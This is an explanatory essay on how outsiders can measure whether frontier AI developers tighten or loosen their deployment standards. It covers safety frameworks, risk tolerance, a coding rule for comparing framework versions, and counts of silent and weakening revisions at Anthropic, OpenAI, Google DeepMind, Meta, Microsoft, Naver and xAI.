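# How to measure whether frontier AI developers are tightening or loosening their deployment standards

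## Deployment decisions, safety frameworks and risk appetite

A deployment standard is the set of conditions that an AI developer requires a model to meet before anyone may use it. The standards that matter most are those of frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI whose general-purpose models match or exceed the most capable in existence. These companies largely set their own limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, decides how often a catastrophic accident may occur. Because a company that sets its own limits can also change them, regulators, customers and competitors have reason to ask whether a developer is becoming stricter or laxer, and how outsiders could tell.

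### What a developer decides

A deployment decision is a developer's choice to release, restrict, delay, withdraw or withhold a model, inside or outside the company. The narrowest release is internal use, where only the developer's own staff can run the model, perhaps to write code or do research. With limited access, the developer picks the customers or testers. In a general release, anyone can use the model through an app or a paid programming interface, but it still runs on machines the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, add filters later or switch the model off. A developer that releases the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, loses these controls. Anyone with a copy can run it, alter it and train the safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

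Counting only public releases would miss changes in how developers deploy models internally. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how they make those decisions than about external releases. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. These are sealed-off computing environments during research, close monitoring and tests of whether the model behaves as intended during internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale during external deployment. If a developer tightened its standards for external deployment while loosening those for internal deployment, the public record would show only the tightening.

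### From test to release

Suppose a developer has nearly finished training a model called Heron. Its staff first test Heron for dangerous abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for such abilities, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The threats these developers most often plan for are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. To test for the biological threat, Heron's developer recruits volunteers with a basic science degree, gives half of them Heron and the other half ordinary search tools, and asks experts to grade their written plans for producing a known pathogen. The Heron group does far better. Such results depend heavily on the testers' effort, because testers who give a model few tools, or who stop at its first refusal, will get a low score from a dangerous model. Only seven of the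 twelve developers state an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities.

The staff then compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", beyond the tools available in 2021, in creating known threats. The developer judges whether Heron's help counts as meaningful. Good practice would also leave a safety margin, in case the tests understated the model's abilities or the model improves after testing. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave this margin out.

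The developer decides that Heron has crossed the line, so it must add safeguards. Some safeguards protect the weights from theft, and others, such as filters on what users ask and what the model answers, limit misuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal as an if-then pair: if a measure of danger reaches one set level, a measure of the safeguards must reach another. Heron's developer has set the safeguard level at 99 blocked attempts out of 100. Its red team, staff who attack the safeguards as a malicious user would, gets through six times in a hundred. The developer adds a second filter, and the red team tries again and gets through once in a hundred. The risk that remains is the residual risk.

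An internal committee then reviews the results and recommends what to do, and an executive accepts or overrules the recommendation. For Heron, they decide on a month of use by staff, then access for two hundred vetted companies, then general release, and they keep the weights private. If the red team had kept getting past the safeguards, the developer should have continued adding more or halted the deployment. The developer must also keep reassessing the model after launch, since a safeguard can fail in use and the developer may then have to recall the model.

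When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Not every model gets its own card. For example, OpenAI's *Safety* index page lists the October 2026 entry for GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card.

The decision about Heron could have come out differently under the same published policy. The testers could have stopped after a week, the staff could have read "meaningful" more generously, the red team could have tried a hundred easier attacks, or the executive could have overruled the committee. Outsiders see the policy beforehand and the system card afterwards, and have to guess at most of what happened in between.

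### Safety frameworks since 2023

The policy in that story is a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

METR introduced the concept of a safety framework in 2023. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework dates from September of that year, according to METR's archive *Published company policies*, and OpenAI first published its framework that December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the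 next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

The commitments are voluntary, but their wording is fairly firm. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA's plain-text copy, 2024) commits signatories to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They agree to develop and deploy further only if they assess that residual risk would stay below those thresholds, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model "at all". They also agree that if their approaches change, they will explain why in public updates. To check this last promise, an outsider needs only two versions of a framework and whatever the company published alongside the second.

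By December 2025 four more companies had joined, and METR counted twelve published frameworks. Ten came from original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two came from Magic and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* separately lists six signatories that had published no comparable framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. A measure based only on published frameworks would therefore have no starting data on Mistral or Zhipu.

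The twelve documents differ a good deal in substance. All cover safeguards at deployment and provide for later updates, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. METR counted only whether an element was present, so a vague threshold counts the same as a precise one.

Safety frameworks also change often. METR's archive holds nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 or later. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A fuller framework does not by itself show that standards have tightened. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, noted in its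 *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, but complained that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

### Risk appetite and risk tolerance

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk a developer is willing to take to achieve its aims. Heron's developer might accept some risk of misuse to sell the first good biology assistant, but much less to sell a better chatbot. Risk tolerance is a stated limit on acceptable risk, ideally given as a probability and a severity of harm.

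Older industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier developers offer little that is comparable. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in high-risk industries, and every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. The frameworks' thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

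Developers mostly offer capability thresholds instead, as an imperfect proxy for risk. The danger from Heron depends on what Heron can do, but also on how many people want to misuse it and how easily they can get laboratory supplies. If supplies became easier to get next year, the risk would rise but the threshold would stay the same. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of insights from the AI Action Summit, reports that discussion participants raised the difficulty of translating between risk thresholds and capability thresholds.

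When a developer states no risk tolerance, an observer has to infer it from the developer's conduct. A developer's stated appetite is the one it declares in its framework and public statements. Its revealed appetite is the one an observer infers from the models it releases and the safeguards it puts on them. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer that states no tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of mitigations, and that third parties find this implicit tolerance hard to scrutinise. Had Heron gone on general release while the red team was still succeeding in six of every hundred attempts, its developer would have revealed a larger appetite than its own rule allowed.

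Inferring a developer's risk appetite from its conduct has a serious weakness, though, because conduct also depends on how large the developer believes the risk is. Two developers could release equally capable models behind identical filters, even if one believed the yearly chance of a catastrophe was one in ten thousand and the other believed it was one in ten million. The first would have a much larger appetite for risk. Similarly, a developer whose staff grew more optimistic about the danger would look from outside just like one that had become more willing to take risks. Separating appetite from belief takes some evidence of what the developer thought the risk was.

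The choice of baseline is a further difficulty. Many developers assess marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds relative to some point of comparison. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers variously compare against human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If a developer allows each new model to be 10% riskier than its predecessor, ten releases could each meet that standard and together raise the risk to about 2.6 times its starting level. OpenAI's biology threshold avoids this particular drift because its baseline is fixed at the tools available in 2021.

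### Why change matters, and why it is hard to see

Some harms from frontier AI could be irreversible or global, so a regulator that waits for casualty figures may act too late. Changes in deployment standards can come well before any harm. Regulators also have a legal reason to track these changes, because California and the European Union now tie duties to developers' safety frameworks. A company that weakens its framework may therefore reduce what officials can hold it to.

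A developer's deployment standards also affect its customers and rivals. A bank that builds a product on another company's model can inherit operational and liability risks, and it chose that model based on the safeguards in place at the time. When one developer commits to precise thresholds or outside audits, its rivals have a harder time calling such measures impractical. But several developers also measure their risk relative to competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards weaken across the whole field. If one company loosens its safeguards, the limit can loosen for another that hasn't changed its own policy.

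Changes in deployment standards are hard for outsiders to see because developers write the standards, apply them and report on the result. Most of the twelve developers scored by Stelling and colleagues use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development. It is also hard to trace how developers apply their standards, because it is often unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. The median developer scored 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored 0% for internal audit. These scores are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Without change logs, outsiders also can't easily distinguish a sensible revision from a retreat from earlier commitments, and the same researchers found some commitments that had weakened without clear justification.

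Developers have begun to give outsiders limited access. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments cover models during training and internal use, the stages the public knows least about. The commentator thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but judged that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

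Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This arrangement offers a good deal more than a system card, but it is a pilot at one company, and someone would have to repeat it on comparable terms to detect a change in standards.

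## Deciding what counts as a tighter or looser standard

In a single month, a developer could add a filter to its newest model, soften the wording of its safety framework, and release a system far more dangerous than its last one. The model's safeguards would be stronger, the rule for which safeguards a model needs would be weaker, and the residual risk might have risen or fallen. Someone who asks only whether the developer has "become stricter" could support either answer by choosing which of these to measure.

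A deployment standard is a rule, so measuring standards means tracking changes in the rule. A standard has tightened if the new version forbids a deployment that the old one allowed, or attaches more conditions to it, given the same model, test results and outside circumstances. It has loosened if the reverse is true. A revision that tightens the standard in some cases and loosens it in others is mixed.

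### Five components of a standard

A deployment rule has at least five components, and each can change independently. Suppose Heron's developer had written its rules as follows.

| Component | Heron's rule | A looser version |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Safeguards apply once volunteers with the model score twice as well as those with search tools | Three times as well |
| Safeguard required | Block 99 of 100 attacks | Block 95 of 100 |
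| Evidence demanded | A month of red-team attacks, including new ones | A week, reusing old attacks |
| Exceptions | The executive may overrule the committee, with written reasons | The executive may overrule the committee |
| Consequence of failing | No release until the model passes | The developer will consider further measures |

A developer that announces it has "raised the bar" could have loosened its standard or tightened it. Raising the threshold at which safeguards apply loosens the standard, because a model can become more dangerous before any are required, while raising the required blocking rate tightens it.

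The components also interact. If the developer raised its blocking requirement to 99.5 but let the red team reuse attacks that the filters already catch, the requirement would be easier to meet than before. A broad power to grant exceptions can make the other four components close to advisory. For example, OpenAI's framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Stelling and colleagues also looked at the consequence of failing, and no developer they assessed scored above 50% for a clear policy of halting until its safeguards are good enough.

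Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, used a similar scheme to compare successive versions of developers' frameworks. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters the scope of a commitment, its threshold, the actor responsible, the strength of the obligation, what the developer must disclose, or the consequence. Most of these correspond to the five components. Strength of obligation applies to all five, since a move from "will" to "may" loosens whichever component the sentence is about. Changes of scope, actor and consequence made up most of the material changes in the documents, so Zhu rejected coding only changes in verbs like "will" and "may", even though they are easy to spot.

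### When the model changes and the rule does not

Suppose the developer released Heron's predecessor, Egret, with filters that blocked 98 of every 100 attacks. Heron's filters block 99. The developer might well call these its strongest safeguards yet, and that would be true.

But the policy might always have required 98 for models below the threshold and 99 for models above it. In that case, the developer applied its existing standard to a more dangerous model, Heron, and the standard didn't tighten. Nor would the standard loosen if the developer later released a small, weak model with lighter filters.

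Alternatively, the policy might have required 98 for every model until the developer rewrote it before Heron's release, in which case the standard did tighten. The releases are identical in both histories, so an observer can distinguish them only by reading the dated versions of the policy.

The opposite mistake is harder to catch. If the developer raises the threshold while Heron is in training, Heron never crosses it and is released with Egret's 98. An observer who compares only the safeguards on successive models would record no change, even though the old rule would have required more.

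Vague thresholds make this worse, because a developer can change how it applies them without changing the text. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, criticises "meaningful uplift" as too imprecise to enforce consistently. If staff read "meaningful" as a doubling for Egret and a tripling for Heron, the developer has loosened its standard in practice.

### Stricter safeguards and higher risk

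Even a real tightening of the rule doesn't guarantee a fall in risk. A simple formula shows why:

**residual risk = exposure × capability uplift × safeguard failure rate**

Exposure is the number of misuse attempts in a year. Capability uplift is the average harm that an attempt adds if it gets past the safeguards, compared with what the same person could have done without the model. The safeguard failure rate is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards.

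Suppose a thousand people a year try to misuse a model called Egret, its safeguards fail 2% of the time, and each success adds a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe. Twenty attempts get through, so the yearly risk is about 20 in a million. The developer then tightens its rule and halves the failure rate to 1% for a later model, Heron. But Heron is three times as helpful to an attacker, so each success now adds three in a million. Ten attempts get through, and the yearly risk is about 30 in a million. The risk has risen by half even though the safeguards fail half as often. To keep the risk at its earlier level, the developer would have needed to cut the failure rate to about 0.67%.

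The formula simplifies one that Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use for misuse in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They multiply the yearly number of attacks by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They also scale the result by how the developer releases the model. Public API access counts as 1, restricted access as less than 1, and open weights can count as more. So if Heron were released only to vetted companies and exposure fell by nine-tenths, the risk would drop to 3 in a million with the same filters. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, makes the general point that a model's risk can change with the conditions of deployment.

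In multiplying, we assumed, among other things, that each person tries only once. Someone who made a hundred independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of getting past Egret's safeguards and about a 63% chance of getting past Heron's. Against attackers that persistent, halving the failure rate prevents only about a quarter of the successes, and Heron's extra uplift would more than double the risk.

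The absolute numbers deserve little confidence. Anterola and colleagues describe their own cyber parameters as illustrative, and they start from an estimate of global cybercrime losses with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. Comparisons are somewhat safer. If a developer releases two models on the same terms to similar users, the unknown exposure cancels out, and an observer needs only the ratio of the uplifts and the ratio of the failure rates.

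### The missing risk tolerances

If Heron's developer had stated a risk tolerance of 25 in a million a year, much of this difficulty would go away. Egret's risk of 20 would be within the tolerance, while Heron's risk of 30 would exceed it, however good its filters were. Raising the tolerance from 25 to 40 later would clearly be a loosening. As Stelling and colleagues note, an explicit tolerance gives outsiders a reference point that makes weakening visible.

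Real frameworks don't specify what probability of catastrophe the developer would accept. Of the twelve developers Stelling and colleagues scored, Meta did best on this point, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. The others scored below 10%. Several frameworks describe the harms they are meant to prevent. The xAI framework they scored refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither gives a probability, so readers can't tell whether the developer would accept a one-in-ten chance of such harm or only one in a billion.

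The frameworks are just as weak on safeguards. No developer scored above 10% for setting a measurable level that its protections against misuse must reach, so none of the twelve has a real equivalent of Heron's 99 in 100. None of them showed in advance that its safeguards would keep residual risk within tolerable limits once a model crossed the threshold.

Some of this reticence is reasonable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine release decisions, and they warn that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They still recommend that developers set risk limits, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. That approach seems right to me, but it would still require developers to write the limits down.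 Governments haven't filled the gap either. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), no single authoritative set of thresholds exists.

A limit does not have to be a number, and its type affects what "unchanged" means. Ziosi and colleagues describe several criteria from older industries. One requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, so it becomes stricter as protection gets cheaper. A developer that kept its 99% filter after a 99.9% filter became affordable would no longer meet this standard, even if the standard's text had not changed. A principle in European transport instead requires a new system to bring no more risk than the existing state of the art, so Heron would fail if it were judged against Egret.

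### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. In its version, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic reasons that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted similar provisions.

The reasoning has some merit. If anyone can download an unprotected model as capable as Heron, a would-be poisoner whom Heron refuses can use that model instead. Heron's filters then prevent little harm and still inconvenience honest chemists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage against a careless one.

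But when several companies have the same clause, one lapse can spread to all of them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that measuring risk against existing models could let total risk grow exponentially. The argument about small increments also holds only if the rival's model is as capable, as easy to obtain and likely to remain available. If the rival withdraws its model a month later, the relaxed safeguards become the weak point.

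Suppose a developer adds such a clause and never uses it. Zhu codes the addition as a weakening based on the text alone, and the same-model test gives the same result. The old and new policies permit the same releases in the circumstances that have occurred so far, but the new one permits more if a rival behaves recklessly, which is when a commitment would matter most. Similarly, a new exclusion makes an insurance policy worth less even before anyone has claimed.

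I think policy and conduct should be recorded separately, so that adding an exception clause doesn't count against a developer's conduct. The policy record should list the new clause as a loosening of exceptions, dated to the day the developer publishes it. If the developer later invokes the clause, that goes only in the conduct record, so that one loosening isn't counted twice. A clause in the first version of a framework is part of the starting level, so it doesn't count as a change.

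A threshold can also depend on competitors. The Meta framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed applied only where a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Once a rival's model could enable the same scenario, the restriction would stop applying to Meta's, without Meta revising the framework or invoking any provision of it. A coder should record no change in the text, but note that whether the restriction applies depends on what competitors' models can do.

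### Learning or loosening

Developers wrote their first frameworks before they had much experience of the models those frameworks would govern, so some thresholds were bound to be badly placed and some required tests useless. A developer that could never drop a bad requirement would waste effort on it and probably write vaguer commitments next time. Stelling and colleagues accept that some weakened wording may reflect this kind of learning.

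A revision can loosen a standard even when the developer made it because of something it learned, since "looser" describes only the direction of the change. Suppose Heron's developer required a volunteer study every three months, found over two years that a cheap automated test predicted the result every time, and then moved to a yearly study. The developer now demands less evidence, so the standard has loosened on that component, though the developer may have been entirely right to loosen it. Under Zhu's coding, Anthropic's removal of its unilateral commitment to pause counts as a weakening, even though the company explained the removal at length in 2026.

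Two tests help to separate the reasons for a revision, and a developer that cites only "experience", with no data, fails both. The more useful test is whether the developer can point to evidence that predates the revision and that an outsider can check, such as the two years of paired results. A developer that has learned something should also be able to show that residual risk is no higher under the new rule than under the old one, or else admit that it now accepts more risk.

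Suspicion is reasonable when a developer changes a rule and a model in training would have failed the old version but passes the new one. Stelling and colleagues note that changes near high-stakes deployment decisions are especially hard to interpret. But a developer also learns most about a threshold when a model approaches it, because staff test hardest then and discover that the threshold was badly drawn. An observer should therefore ask for more evidence when the timing is suspicious, but timing alone can't show whether the developer changed the rule to let the model pass.

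Another check is whether the developer's revisions ever tighten its rules. A company that finds every year that its rules were too strict, and never that they were too lax, is probably learning selectively. But if its first draft promised too much, honest corrections would all loosen the rules for a while.

### A coding rule

The following rule adapts Zhu's rule to the five components. Applying it requires two versions of a framework and a coder who knows nothing about the company's motives.

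1. Take one commitment from the earlier version and find its counterpart in the later one, even if it has moved or changed its number. If it has gone, code it as looser. If it survives only in another document, flag the move and check whether that document binds the developer as firmly.
2. Decide which components differ: threshold, safeguard, evidence, exceptions or consequence. Make a separate entry for each. If only the phrasing differs, code no change.
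3. For each entry, apply both versions to the same model, with the same test results and the same behaviour by competitors. If the later version permits more or demands less, code it as looser. If it permits less or demands more, code it as tighter. If one component moves both ways, code it as looser and flag it as mixed, so that others can recount without it.
4. Treat "will" and "must" as stronger than "intend" or "aim", those as stronger than "may" or "consider", and "recommend" as weakest. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" counts as a change. Dropping one that follows "for example" does not.
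5. Look through the later version for commitments and exceptions with no counterpart in the earlier one, and code them in the same way, whether or not the developer has used them.
6. Write the developer's reason, and the evidence for it, in a separate column. Never change the direction because the reason is good.
7. If the wording is too vague to settle step 3, code "cannot tell".

Some evidence suggests that readers can apply rules like these consistently. Zhu gave the codebook and fifty sampled items to two language models that hadn't done the original coding. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they matched the existing codes at 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, and at 0.92 on what kind of change it was. But no human other than Zhu coded independently, so anyone adopting such a rule should have a second person code a sample first.

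Suppose the developer's latest revision raises the required blocking rate for all models from 98% to 99% and adds a competitor clause. The coder records the safeguard as tighter and the exceptions as looser, and keeps both entries. Offsetting one against the other would require guessing how likely a reckless rival is, and two coders would guess differently.

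## Comparing successive versions of safety frameworks

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 and explained the change in about 14,000 words. Zhu traced the old policy's 69 commitments into the new text and counted 86 material changes, including additions. Anthropic identified only 28 of these in its explanation. The explanation is informative about why the company changed course, but an observer has to compare the two policies commitment by commitment to find the remaining changes.

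### Archiving every version

Developers don't always keep old versions online, so comparing them starts with building an archive. Zhu looked first at each developer's framework page and version history, then at announcement posts, then at captures in the Internet Archive. Zhu used other people's trackers only as leads and didn't treat a gap in the numbering as evidence of a missing version. Zhu stored each file with its date, its source and a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the file changes.

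The hash is useful because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number, so an observer who relied on version numbers would miss the change. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most were trivial (one corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname), but Meta's replacement of version 1.1 in March 2025 contained two material changes. Meta narrowed the framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the best existing ones. It also changed the condition for withholding a model from uplift towards "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario".

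The archive should also include the documents that developers publish alongside their frameworks, since a commitment that disappears from one may survive in another. Researchers should save these documents on the day they appear, because developers can later withdraw them. The changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the portal that hosts them, so outsiders can't check its description of the changes.

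Zhu's corpus contains 43 framework files, counting the replacements, and nine companion documents from twelve developers. Only seven developers had published at least two labelled versions, which gave nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Anthropic had published redlines, marked-up copies showing every edit, for five of its pairs. Zhu left those five pairs out of the main analysis, along with one other Anthropic revision and Google DeepMind's first revision, and traced the remaining twelve.

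### Splitting, matching and coding

The next step is to split the earlier version into commitments. Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". "We test every model for biological risk" counts as one of the strongest commitments, because a policy in the present tense describes what the company always does. Definitions, descriptions of the risks and reports of past tests don't count.

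The coder then matches the commitments across the two versions and looks for new ones, as in the earlier coding rule. Every commitment gets one of six codes. The codes for Heron's developer might look like this.

| Code | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Retained | Red-team attacks last a month | The red team attacks for one month |
| Strengthened | Filters block 98 of 100 attacks | Filters block 99 of 100 attacks |
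| Weakened | The developer will halt the release | The developer will consider halting the release |
| Removed | The committee publishes its reasons | Nothing |
| Relocated | Outside experts audit security every year | Nothing, but a separate security document has it |
| Added | Nothing | An outside laboratory tests each model |

Zhu's twelve pairs produced 710 rows of this kind. Each commitment gets a single code, so one that was tightened in some respects and loosened in others is coded as weakened and flagged. Under the coding rule for Heron's policy, each component gets its own entry, which takes longer but records the tightening separately.

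### The silent revision rate

The coder should read the developer's own account of the revision only after coding the changes. This account may be a changelog, a redline or an announcement post, but not an employee's personal blog. For each material change, the coder asks whether someone who read only this account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Suppose Heron's developer cut its red-teaming from a month to a week. If its changelog reads "we shortened red-teaming", the change is announced. If it reads "we updated our red-teaming requirements", the change is partially announced, because readers can tell which requirement changed but not whether it was tightened or loosened. If it reads "we made various refinements", the change is silent.

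Zhu calls the share of material changes that the account fails to identify the silent revision rate, and calculates it in two ways.

**strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes**

**lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes**

Of the 86 material changes in Anthropic's version 3.0, 28 were announced, 31 were partially announced and 27 were silent. For the partially announced changes, the account identified the right part of the policy but did not describe what had changed. The strict rate counts these changes as silent and is (27 + 31) ÷ 86, or 67%, while the lenient rate leaves them out and is 27 ÷ 86, or 31%.

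The rate of silent changes cannot be calculated for a developer that publishes no account of its revisions. xAI explained none of its four revisions, which together contained 88 material changes, so the pooled figures exclude it. Excluding such developers would reward them for saying nothing. If all 88 changes counted as silent, the pooled strict rate would rise from 64% to 71%, and the lenient rate from 30% to 43%. It seems better to report "no account" separately, as the worst grade, than to leave the cell blank.

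Zhu's counts for the twelve pairs are as follows. "Weakened" includes removed and relocated commitments.

| Revision | Form of account | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
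| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | Itemised | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | None | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | None | 17 | 10 | 7 | – | – |
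| xAI, August to December 2025 | None | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | None | 24 | 10 | 10 | – | – |

### What developers announce

Across the eight revisions with an account of the changes, 252 of 392 material changes were silent on the strict reading (64%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and 118 on the lenient reading (30%, interval 26% to 35%). The best of the eight accounts, for Google DeepMind's version 3.1, identified 14 of 27 changes.

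Longer explanations didn't help much. Anthropic's 14,000-word account left two-thirds of its changes unidentified, while Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 did better. Itemised changelogs had a somewhat lower strict rate than narrative posts (61% against 70%), but with only eight revisions Zhu couldn't distinguish that gap from chance. The number of items may matter more. Microsoft covered 21 changes with six items and reached a strict rate of 86%, whereas OpenAI covered 42 with twelve and reached 57%.

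A redline avoids most of this because it marks every edit. Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and the redline marked all five material changes. Anthropic's accompanying prose did not identify two of them on the strict reading. But a redline also marks every corrected date and inserted word, so readers must still work out which edits matter and whether they loosen anything. Zhu therefore recommends that developers list each material change and its direction.

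The direction of the changes matters more for measuring deployment standards than whether the developer announced them. Of the 306 material changes that Zhu could trace from an earlier version to a later one, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. (The counts by revision add up to 307, a discrepancy too small to affect the share.) Nine of the twelve revisions weakened more commitments than they strengthened, and the share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out.

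Developers also announced weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient reading, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. So developers mostly mentioned the part of the policy they had weakened, but were vaguer about the direction of the change than when they had strengthened something. Zhu does not infer intent from this, and suggests that changelog writers may simply be promoting the new measures.

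This makes changelogs a biased source, though the bias isn't huge. Counting only the announced changes in those eight revisions gives 57 weakenings and 26 strengthenings, a weakening share of 69%. Comparing the full texts gives 187 weakenings and 54 strengthenings, or 78%. The changelogs show the right direction but understate how much weakenings outnumber strengthenings.

### Changes at five developers

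Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in two steps. Version 1.0 committed the company to pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for a model's level of danger. Version 2.0, of October 2024, replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and let executives approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's changelog.

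In version 2.2, Anthropic still said it would pause training of a sufficiently capable model until its security standard was in place. Version 3.0 replaced this with a promise to delay development and deployment as needed if Anthropic is in the lead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Zhu codes this change as announced. In the post Zhu quotes, Anthropic said it wanted unilateral commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and would keep mapping the risks that the whole industry needs to address together.

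Gallagher reports fuller reasons from two Anthropic leaders in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

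Karnofsky makes a serious argument that a softer rule might produce more honest tests, because testers have a reason not to find danger if finding it would stop their company's business. He also said that he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure, so by his own account the damage was still only a risk. Kaplan's reason explains why Anthropic would accept a looser rule, but it gives no grounds for thinking that the looser rule is equally safe.

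In the same revision, Anthropic made changes it didn't explain. It dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than the baseline. It also moved its provisions on security audits to the Frontier Compliance Framework without saying so. The old provisions called for independent validation of the company's risk assessments, as well as periodic tests by renowned outside experts. The compliance framework says that security controls are regularly tested and independently reviewed, which a much lighter audit could satisfy.

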